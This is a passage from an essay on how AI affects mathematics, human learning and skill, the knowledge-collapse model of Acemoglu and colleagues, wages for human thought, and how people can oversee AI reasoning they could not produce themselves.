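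It is much less clear where mathematics stands now. People are making the Unique Games proof easier to understand, but nobody has yet reported a stronger theorem. On her first night with the paper, Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof using a different and more natural code. If she finds it, people will have improved on the machine in a way that wouldn't show up in a list of solved problems. They have hardly begun to look for such improvements for the Riemann hypothesis. People might also be able to make proofs clearer long after they can no longer strengthen the results, but perhaps only because companies have put little effort into making AI write well.

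A count like djbinder's can't measure any of this, because it records a problem as solved whether or not people could have improved the solution. It will also become less informative as the famous problems run out. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that mathematicians have sorted by significance. That collection would at least show whether AI is still progressing to harder and more important problems.

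To apply Siegel's distinction, researchers could take a sample of AI proofs and give each to a group of specialists to work on for six months, with whatever AI help they like. A newer model would work on the same proofs alone. Independent judges, not knowing which results were which, would then compare them for strength, generality, length and clarity. If the specialists regularly did better, people would still be contributing something. If the model alone did as well on all four, human mathematicians would no longer be improving on the AI's work, as happened to human players in centaur chess in the 2010s.

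Nobody can yet tell how much guidance like Alpöge's helps. His guidance and OpenAI's single prompts have both produced major theorems, but on different problems and with different models, so a fair comparison would have to use the same model for both.

Mathematicians' understanding of AI proofs should be measured separately. For each important proof, researchers could record the time between the Lean check and the first lecture or paper from which other specialists can learn the argument. For the Unique Games Conjecture, the first talks came about three weeks after the release. Researchers could then ask specialists who had learned the argument to reconstruct its main steps without help and to use the method on a problem the machine had not solved. If the delay before the first explanation grows as proofs get longer, mathematicians will know more and more theorems without knowing why they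 are true.

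## Whether people think less well when machines think for them

Human thinking could remain just as valuable and still become rare. People who let machines reason for them may reason less and eventually become bad at it. Go players improved after AlphaGo, but they were preparing for games they would have to play without AI. Most people who use AI for homework or office work don't have to prepare to work without it.

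### Plato's warning about writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth offered King Thamus the art of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that people who can look things up will stop exercising their memories, and that those who read a lot without a teacher will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words again.

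Thamus was right that people would lose a skill. Performers in cultures without writing have recited epics that last many hours, which few literate people could do now. In return, writing let people check a long calculation, compare two accounts of an event and build on the work of people who had died. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) add that printing spread general knowledge and that calculators raised the standard expected of mathematicians. They think this history should make people less confident in new predictions of mental decline, though it doesn't refute them.

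Writing, however, mainly took over storing information. Readers still had to work out whether an argument was valid, which an AI model can also do. Klowden and Tao make a similar point about the printing press, which changed how ideas spread while people went on creating them. The precedent suggests that people will lose whatever skill they stop using, and that the loss may be worthwhile if they don't need the skill for the work that remains. With AI, that work may be choosing questions and judging answers, and nobody knows how well people can do either without having practised the reasoning themselves.

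### Effort, learning and loss

Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool or another agent cognitive offloading. It can have three effects, which people discussing AI often confuse. Suppose a law firm starts using AI to summarise contracts. A lawyer who reads a summary instead of the contract puts in less effort, but she may be as capable as ever. A trainee who reads only summaries may never learn to read a contract. A partner who has read contracts well for twenty years may gradually lose the ability if he relies on summaries.

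These effects also need different evidence. Researchers can observe effort during the task. To show that the trainee failed to learn, they have to compare her unaided work with that of trainees who practised without AI. To show that the partner lost a skill, they need to know how good he was before.

### Less effort during a task

The best-known experiment on effort is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). In three sessions, 54 people from universities around Boston wrote short essays, a third of them with ChatGPT, a third with a search engine and a third with no tools. The researchers recorded electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and used it to estimate how strongly signals in different parts of the brain were connected. The connections were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools.

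After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two people in each of the other groups. This result attracted a lot of attention, but people apparently could remember their essays once they had a reason to try. In the second session, when everyone knew the question was coming, only four ChatGPT users failed to give a correct quotation, again compared with two in each of the other groups.

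The brain measurements are weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. They also couldn't tell how Kosmyna's team had corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests, some of which would look significant by chance. Kosmyna herself warned against overinterpreting the results. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, she said that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, since it can be a sign of inefficient thinking or overload.

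Eighteen participants came back for a fourth session and switched conditions. The former ChatGPT users, now writing without help, had lower brain connectivity than the unaided group had in its third session, but higher than that group had in its first. A lack of practice could explain the gap with the third session, since they were writing unaided for the first time in the study, though some readers took it as a sign of lasting harm. They were also rewriting an essay on a familiar topic, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

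Surveys point the same way, but they rely on self-reports. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who use generative AI at work for examples of how they used it. Those more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. People who trust the AI may be lazy, or they may sensibly check a tool less once it has proved reliable. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) found lower engagement among students who used ChatGPT, but acknowledges that people often judge their own thinking badly. *PAUSE* (2026), a review of research on offloading, describes a study of 666 people by Michael Gerlich in which heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking. This correlation can't show whether AI use weakened their thinking or weaker thinkers used AI more.

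As one would expect, people seem to put less effort into work that a machine is doing for them, and the studies give little reason to doubt it. But lower effort can be harmless, as when someone uses a calculator to split a restaurant bill and loses nothing she needs.

### Failure to learn

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested learning more directly, in an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some used only their books and notes, some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some used a version called GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers.

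Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group in practice but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. Good practice scores were therefore a poor guide to what students had learned, and so were the students' own judgements. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that those with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better.

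Most students with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions, so the two tools differed in accuracy as well as in giving hints. Some of the harm may have come from copying wrong answers. If so, today's far more accurate models might do less damage.

Later experiments make that explanation less likely. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults fraction problems and gave some of them a chatbot that already had the correct solutions and would supply one if they typed "answer?". After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants who had had the chatbot solved 57 per cent of these, and the others solved 74 per cent.

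The size of that gap was partly an accident of the design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass that test by copying. Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71 per cent against 77, or about one extra failure for every five or six people. It was still statistically significant. The results of the second experiment also varied with how people said they had used the chatbot:

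| Group | Solved without help | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Had no chatbot | 77% | 7% |
| Used it mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Used it for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but did not use it | 89% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no chatbot. The table isn't proof that asking for answers caused the lower score, because people chose how to use the chatbot. Those who ignored it did better than those who never had it, so people who made different choices probably differed to begin with. The groups' scores had not differed significantly in the earlier test, but that test had only three easy problems, so it couldn't detect small differences between people.

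Professional programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had people learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and those with AI did not finish significantly faster and scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards. Participants who asked the AI about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

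All these experiments were short. Evidence over longer periods is only beginning to appear, and most of it is observational. *PAUSE* analyzes 3.2 million exchanges between students and a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could do for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Other things also changed for students in those years, but supervision at least ensured that AI was not producing the test answers.

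*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. They practised on a website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, and Yao linked their records to the entry lists of international contests that forbid it. Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI even if one has learned from it and the other has only copied. Yao's findings fit the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds select people who use AI to supplement their own practice rather than replace it. However, ambitious programmers are an unusual group, and an upcoming contest gives them a strong reason to practise.

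Pooling the studies has not yet settled much. A meta-analysis of university teaching, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant differences in AI's effects between academic subjects, between short and long courses, or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. Such differences may be small, or there may have been too few studies to detect them. An average effect is also hard to interpret if some students could use AI in the final test and others could not. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly perform better with AI but then perform no better or worse without it.

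Randomised trials with schoolchildren, programmers and other adults provide fairly strong evidence that people learn less when AI gives them the answers. The effect persisted when Liu and colleagues corrected the design of their study. The size of the effect after years of use is unknown.

### Losing a skill already held

There is much less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. The most important study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), looked at colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it.

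In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. If the difference reflects lost skill, doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred. These doctors were experienced, so a failure to learn the job can't explain the drop.

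But the study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients. The doctors may also have been busier or more tired. Liu and colleagues describe the existing evidence on deskilling as largely correlational and cite this study as an example. Even if AI caused the decline, three months is a short time for an expert to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. Doctors may instead have become less vigilant because they were used to a program warning them, in which case reminders and unaided practice might quickly restore their performance.

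Liu's experiments on fractions raise a similar question, since the adults already knew how to do fractions and can't have forgotten in ten minutes. The researchers suggest that people who get instant answers come to expect them, and so give up sooner when they have to work alone. The participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on correct answers. And the people without a chatbot had just practiced on a dozen problems. So the experiments are better evidence that people lost momentum than that they lost skill.

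The claim that experts lose skill when they rely on AI therefore rests mainly on one observational study and the familiar experience of getting rusty. The claim is plausible, and such a loss would be serious in medicine, but nobody has yet measured how quickly experts' skills decline over years of using AI, or how quickly they recover.

### Tools that help people learn

Some AI tools do help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those given none. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains, though the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison shows that good explanations from a machine are better than none, but not what happens when a student can ask the machine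 to do the problem.

Other successful designs restrict the AI or make students account for how they use it. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentor for disadvantaged students that could discuss strategy but not supply answers, and finds that it helped them manage their own learning. In *From tool to scaffold*, Saudi students of English kept logs of their AI use and checked its output. According to the study, the same tools may do harm without this structure, or when students are too weak at critical thinking to notice a mistake.

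These results fit the experiments that found harm. People usually do fine when they use AI to understand a problem but learn less when they use it to avoid the problem. But GPT Tutor, the best-known tool with safeguards, only prevented the harm. Its students did far better than the control group in practice but no better in the exam. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, points out that they tested one tool with fairly simple instructions, and better tutors may well improve on ordinary lessons.

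A safeguard also works only if students keep using the tool that has it. A student who finds GPT Tutor annoying can open an ordinary chatbot on her phone. When participants in Liu's second experiment could choose freely, 61 per cent said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. Students may therefore need a teacher, or an exam without AI, to give them a reason to use a good tutor as intended.

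### The knowledge collapse model

The harm discussed so far falls on the person who stops practising. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask whether it could spread to everyone else. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms.

When a doctor works through a difficult case, she learns about her patient and a little about the disease, which other doctors can later use. Her reward is a better decision about the patient. The benefit to other doctors doesn't affect how hard she works, because her own contribution to medicine is tiny. If AI gives her good advice about the patient, she has less reason to study the case. Studying it less is a sensible choice for her, but other doctors lose the general knowledge she would have produced.

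The main variables in the model are:

- X, the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate general facts
- e, the effort each person puts into learning
- τ, the accuracy of the AI's advice on particular cases
- I, the number of people who pool what they learn
- Σ², the speed at which general knowledge goes out of date

The stock of knowledge in the next period is given by

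1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

where λ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort produces. Effort increases the stock, and Σ² reduces it as the world changes. Suppose Σ² is 0.5, X is 1 and everyone's effort together adds 1. The stock rises to 2, then falls back to 1 as knowledge goes out of date, so it is stable. If AI cuts the contribution from effort to 0.5 and it stays there, the stock settles at about 0.78.

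In the model, though, effort falls further. General knowledge makes studying a case more worthwhile. A doctor who knows little medicine, for example, gains little from knowing the symptoms. As X falls, people study less, which lowers X again. Whether X collapses depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Let ε be the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for a little more effort falls by 1 per cent. When X is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X to the power ε/2.

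If X has fallen to 0.01, maintaining it takes 0.0001 units of effort, ignoring constants. If ε is 2, people choose 0.01, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, they choose 0.000001, and knowledge declines to zero. The dividing line is ε = 4. At that value, someone who studies ten hours a week would cut back to about six and a half if the reward for studying fell by a tenth.

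If ε is above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the amount a community must start with to avoid this. Beyond a critical accuracy, every community loses all its general knowledge, however much it started with. The change can be abrupt, because a community may still have a fairly large amount of general knowledge when the AI is just below that accuracy.

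Kallel and El Louadi rightly complain that popular summaries turned this conditional result into a prediction that AI will destroy human knowledge. But even when ε is low, general knowledge still falls as AI advice becomes more accurate, only more smoothly, and it approaches zero as the accuracy grows without limit. Under an additional technical condition, people's welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then declines, whether ε is above or below 4.

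### What drives the collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure ε, and it probably varies a lot. A doctor has to pass exams and can lose her licence, so she will still do some learning even when AI gives good advice. Someone who only wants to fix a spreadsheet may immediately stop learning about them.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that advice about a particular case is worthless to people without general knowledge, which is often false. A patient who takes the right pill gets better even if he knows no pharmacology. If AI could choose the treatment and carry it out, people might become very ignorant and still be healthy. They would lose practice, which would matter to anyone who values understanding, but their welfare would not collapse as it does in the model.

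In the basic model, only people produce general knowledge, which is no longer true in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI adds general knowledge at a constant rate. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, though more accurate AI advice still reduces it. But they hold that rate constant while the advice improves, whereas real AI models have become better at both producing general knowledge and giving advice. They also allow AI to help people pool what they know, and find that the original conclusion still holds if this help does not improve too fast. A machine's discovery counts as general knowledge in the model only if people can use it, and mathematicians can't yet use most of what is in the Riemann proof.

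Each generation in the model consists of identical people who make a single choice about effort and are then replaced. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real generations overlap, so grandparents, for example, can pass on what they know to children. Robbins argues that including them would change the model's results about stability. Older people can preserve knowledge for a while, but they can't pass on skills they never acquired, so overlapping generations might delay a collapse rather than prevent it.

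The best real-world evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers had evidently begun to ask the chatbot instead, and nobody else could read its replies. Kallel and El Louadi note that some of the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents. Programmers may also have used the time they saved to solve harder problems and published those solutions.

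Kallel and El Louadi say the model's most distinctive prediction is that AI's advice will eventually get worse, because it draws on knowledge that people have stopped producing. That is a reasonable worry, but in the original equations the AI's accuracy stays fixed and people's ability to benefit from its advice declines. Accurate AI advice over the next twenty years would therefore not be enough to refute the model.

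Acemoglu and colleagues calculate the best policy for a community in danger of collapse. The MIT Stone Center summarises it as a temporary moratorium on AI advice, to rebuild general knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that this could work, since no company wants to make its product worse and a country that acted alone would fall behind. The policy would also deny people good advice in order to make them study. They prefer to improve the sharing of what people learn, which in the model always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. For example, a hospital could pay doctors for the time they spend writing up unusual cases.

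### A study that would settle the question

Companies already have records of how millions of people use AI, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that these mostly show people using abilities they already have. Experiments can measure whether people form new abilities, but these experiments are small and short. A decisive study would need to follow people for years and test them regularly without AI.

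Colonoscopy would be a good place to start, because success is measurable and matters to patients. Researchers could randomly assign hospitals to introduce AI that marks suspicious areas immediately or AI that waits until the doctor has given her own judgement. Hospitals still waiting to introduce AI would serve as a comparison for the first year or two. All the doctors would take tests on recorded examinations before the AI arrived and every six months for at least five years. Using recordings would avoid withholding AI from patients in order to test doctors without it.

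The scores would show whether experienced doctors lost a skill and whether trainees acquired it. The tests should include cases in which the AI is wrong, because a doctor's own ability matters most then. Doctors whose scores fell could then spend a month working unaided. If they recovered within weeks, they had mainly become less vigilant, and an occasional day without AI might be enough to prevent that. If not, they had lost a skill that takes much longer to rebuild.

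The same study could test the first step towards knowledge collapse by counting the useful case reports and training materials the doctors publish. Kallel and El Louadi recommend separating people who contribute less from people who stop contributing, because they expect the second group to drive a collapse. To estimate ε, researchers would also have to vary the reward for learning, for example by paying some doctors more for good results in the unaided tests. Five years would be too short to observe a collapse, but long enough to find out whether doctors respond to incentives anywhere near as strongly as the model requires.

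## Whether societies will still pay for and rely on human thought

A mathematician who loves her subject still needs a salary, and whoever pays it has their own reasons, which could disappear even if her understanding remains as valuable in itself as ever.

### A ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens to wages if AI can do every kind of paid work. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, assumes that running the machines always costs something, because computing is scarce. An employer will then pay a person no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work:

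highest wage for a task = computing the task needs × price of computing

Suppose a translator charges $200 for a medical leaflet, and a machine would need 800 hours on a $2-an-hour chip to translate it as reliably. The machine's cost of $1,600 is no threat to her. If it halves every year, it reaches her fee in year 3:

| Year | Machine's cost per leaflet | Her highest possible fee |
|---|---|---|
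| 0 | $1,600 | $200 |
| 1 | $800 | $200 |
| 2 | $400 | $200 |
| 3 | $200 | $200 |
| 4 | $100 | $100 |
| 5 | $50 | $50 |
| 10 | $1.56 | $1.56 |

The translator's fee stays the same for three years while the cost of machine translation falls, so a steady wage is poor evidence that a job is safe. After that, her fee halves every year, even though she translates as well as before.

How much poorer she becomes depends on prices. If the progress that halves her fee also halves the price of everything she buys, she can buy as much as before. But if half her budget goes on rent, and rent stays the same, the cost of her usual purchases falls by only 25 per cent between years 3 and 4, while her fee falls by 50 per cent. She can then afford two thirds of what she used to buy.

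### When wages still rise

In Restrepo's model, people's total wages never fall below their level before AI. A few workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they produced more there than they were adding in the rest of the economy, moving them would raise total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. Workers in the rest of the economy must therefore add at least as much as they did before AI, and earn at least as much in total.

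The argument holds only if employers compete for workers and pay them the value they add, a small zone can be as productive per person as a whole economy, and nothing is scarce except computing and human skill. The last condition is the most doubtful, because people in the zone would have to outbid data centres for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails in that case, though he expects AI to help increase the supply of both. Even if the proof holds, some people can lose heavily while others gain.

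A worker's wage can rise if AI takes over other parts of the job and makes the worker's remaining part more valuable, or if customers specifically want a person. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which an economy doesn't need more of to grow. In his account, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because automating it would waste computing power. The ceiling on wages applies to that work too, so these jobs can last without their pay rising much.

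In Restrepo's future economy, output keeps growing with the supply of computing, and the share of income paid to workers approaches zero. His paper's title refers to this outcome. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes, their absence would hardly matter.

In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares an economy without AI to a fully automated one, but today's workers start from a partly automated economy. Wages have fallen in the past when machines mainly took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to stop paying workers the value of what they add.

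Thompson and colleagues also think full automation could take a long time. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. For that to be true, the machine would have to start out enormously more expensive than the person, because twenty halvings divide a cost by about a million. Theorem proving had no such gap by October 2026, when OpenAI was spending roughly $1,000 to $11,000 per result, including failures, which is far less than the cost of a mathematician who needs a year to prove such a theorem.

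### Entry-level jobs, enrolment and the share of income

The best evidence that AI has already lowered the price of some human thought concerns new graduates. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a working paper in which economists affiliated with the US Census Bureau ranked college majors by exposure to AI. For graduates in the most exposed majors, which include computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering, the chance of having a job soon after graduation has fallen by five percentage points since ChatGPT appeared, and initial earnings have fallen by 13 per cent. About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hire these graduates, and the rest came from graduates ending up in lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail. The losses shrink as careers progress, but nobody knows yet whether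 they disappear.

I doubt that AI caused all of this. The gap opened immediately after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when few employers had reorganised their work around it and the model could do little of a programmer's job on its own. Technology companies were also cutting staff after a hiring boom, and interest rates had risen sharply. AI's share of the damage has probably grown as the models have improved.

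The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that computer and information science enrolment fell this autumn by 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges and 10.4 per cent at graduate level, while total enrolment hardly changed. The fall follows a boom, however. According to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), four-year programmes had 148,886 computer science students in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. If the 12.4 per cent fall applies to the 2025 count, about 181,000 students remain, still a fifth more than in 2018.

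Fear of AI probably explains part of the decline, but students are not simply avoiding subjects AI does well. Engineering is also among the majors most exposed to AI, yet the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that it gained students in the spring. Some of the interest in computing has moved elsewhere. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that Northwestern University has fewer new computer science majors, but so many students from other subjects want AI classes that the department is trying to hire three more professors.

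Graduate figures are even harder to interpret. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions the cost of study and limits on federal loans alongside uncertainty about AI. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports a fall of about 10 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Those students chose before AI's major research results of 2026, and the number of international graduate students was also falling.

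The share of American income paid to workers is the weakest of the three indicators. Capital's share, which the Stanford tracker measures, was rising long before ChatGPT, so only a clear break from that trend would suggest that AI was having an effect.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, attribute 16 per cent of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in labour's share. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10 per cent more AI capital raises wages by 0.35 per cent, but output by 1.38 per cent. Both results are for an economy that still needs a lot of human labour, and they may not hold near full automation.

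### Thought as raw material

The number theorist Michael Harris objects to the terms on which companies buy human thought, even when they pay well. In Boston Review, he quotes Paul Ford's remark that many leaders of the AI industry "see human thought as raw material", as a steel manufacturer sees ore. In January 2026 the company Handshake AI offered members of his department $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read and summarise research papers.

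Harris calls this a textbook case of alienated labour, Karl Marx's term for work whose product belongs to someone else and is foreign to the worker. The company that commissions the training owns the results, and the mathematicians presumably never learn which company. Harris thinks they have the same relation to the product as people who have tagged images online for less than $2 an hour. Mathematicians normally share their understanding for free, whereas Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, foresees people buying intelligence "from us on a meter".

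Restrepo's ceiling strengthens the complaint. If training a model reduces the computing it needs to do mathematics, it lowers the ceiling on every mathematician's wage, including the wages of those who turned the offer down. Someone who accepts may earn $4,000 a week, and her refusal would protect nobody as long as others said yes. The work can therefore pay each trainer well and still be a bad bargain for the profession. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace all end up helping to build it.

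But most people buy expertise far more often than they sell it. If the price of translating a leaflet falls from $200 to $1.56, a clinic can afford one in every language its patients speak. The clinic saves what the translator loses on the leaflets she would have translated, and patients also get leaflets nobody would have commissioned at the old price. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, takes a similar view of his field in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He fears for his job too, but thinks the aim should be to expand public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries.

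This answers the complaint about money if competition keeps down the price of the metered AI Altman describes. A single supplier could charge the clinic $190 and keep nearly all the gain. Cheap expertise also doesn't make the trainers' work less alienated. Many employees have no claim on what they produce, but this job is unusual because doing it well makes the worker easier to replace. Governments could tax the gains to support people who lose by them. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing its returns.

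### Paying for mathematicians

According to Braverman, people who say research mathematics is finished combine the complaint that supporting mathematicians wastes money with another about mathematicians' social prestige. The two complaints need separate answers because a government can cut funding for a subject the public admires and keep paying for work with little prestige, such as sewer inspection.

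Braverman notes that the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians. If each costs $200,000 a year, a round figure chosen for illustration, the total is $1.6 billion, or about $5 per American. This shows that the country can easily afford them, but not that it benefits from paying them. Funding also can't restore their lost prestige, because prestige depends on how they compare with others.

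Baker observes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that most universities employ lots of mathematicians mainly because lots of undergraduates take mathematics classes. Their jobs are therefore fairly safe as long as students keep coming and universities want researchers to teach them. But a university that decides it needs only teachers could keep its mathematics courses and stop paying for research.

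Matt Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a more immediate problem in university hiring. Editors increasingly agree that journals should judge a paper by its mathematics, however much of it AI produced. Hiring and tenure committees can then learn little about a mathematician's ability from a list of publications, their usual evidence. Baker expects them to value teaching and exposition more. He worries most about graduate students, who chose their career before this change.

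Doctoral students have to make an original contribution, and a supervisor can no longer promise that a machine won't make it first. *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* (Saunders, 2026) puts the number of American doctorates in mathematics and statistics at about 2,000 a year. Harris says that cuts to graduate programmes have reduced the number of mathematics PhDs in the country by 200 this year, which would be about a tenth. AI did not cause those cuts, but a university short of money may find a subject easier to cut if people think machines have finished it. In The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*, Daniel Litt describes a worst case, which he considers unlikely, in which AI produces so much research that there is little incentive to keep human experts.

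### Overseeing reasoning one could not produce

Braverman's main argument for public support is that society needs mathematically trained people to keep humans in charge of the machines. Society once needed such people to build complex systems, and he argues that it will now need them to govern systems that do most of the thinking. He wants them throughout industry, government and daily life as "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that a single failure does not cause a disaster.

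The argument depends on people being able to oversee reasoning beyond their own ability, and sometimes they can. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. Likewise, mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof, which nobody could have written by hand, because they understood the question and the checking method, though not the proof itself.

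Most important decisions have no such check. If an AI model recommends a pension reform whose effects will take thirty years to appear, an official who doesn't follow the reasoning can't wait to see whether the reform works. She can ask for an explanation, but it may mislead her. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, told the Post that leading models explain the easy parts of an argument in too much detail and the hard parts too briefly. A reader who relies on such an explanation will look least closely at the steps most likely to contain a mistake.

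She can also look at the track record and get a second opinion, as patients do with surgeons. A track record is useful when failures are frequent enough to count and small enough to survive. A second opinion is useful when it is independent. Suppose three reviewers each miss one error in ten. If they work independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. If they all repeat the answer of the same AI model, and it misses one error in ten, then one error in ten gets past all three. Multiple layers of review therefore require people who can form their own judgements, and they are likely to lose that ability if they never practise.

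This supports a somewhat different policy from paying 8,000 people to prove theorems. Overseers need to notice when a question is badly posed, test a claim on simple cases and recognise a gap in an argument, and oversight would need many more than 8,000 people with these skills. Research may be the best training for them, or at least for their teachers, but that is a guess. To test it, researchers could plant errors in AI-written arguments and ask specialists, people with good general training and people with neither to find them, all using the same AI tools. If the people with general training caught nearly as many errors as the specialists, oversight would be a strong reason to fund mathematics education but a weak one to fund mathematical research.

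### Signs that support is failing

Falling enrolment could mean that students have lost interest or that institutions have withdrawn places, so applications and funded places need to be counted separately. If places fall while applications hold up, institutions are withdrawing support. If applications fall while funded places go unfilled, young people have lost faith in the career. Researchers would also need to compare subjects where AI is strong with subjects where it is weak, because a general shortage of money or foreign students would affect both.

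| Data | Sign of failing support | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Salaries for human researchers fall after inflation while research budgets as a whole grow | Researchers retire and universities are slow to replace them |
| Hiring | Universities replace research posts with teaching-only posts, and employers stop hiring beginners | A recession, or a correction after a hiring boom |
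| Starting pay | Pay falls for several years relative to that of graduates in less exposed subjects | Too many graduates in one subject |
| Enrolment | Funded doctoral places fall by much more than in less exposed subjects | Loan rules, visa limits and general budget cuts |
| Oversight | Organisations stop employing people with the time and authority to reject a machine's advice | The same people do this work under another job title |

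A one-year decline in a single measure would prove little. But if spending, hiring and doctoral places all fell for five years in several countries with different loan and visa rules, the declines would be hard to explain without AI.

A count of employees is not enough for the oversight row, because an organisation can pay people to approve whatever a machine recommends. Auditors could record how often human reviewers overrule the machine and how often they are right to do so. Reviewers who never overrule it may be supervising an excellent system, so auditors should also insert deliberate mistakes. If the reviewers approve those too, the organisation is paying for human thought without relying on it.
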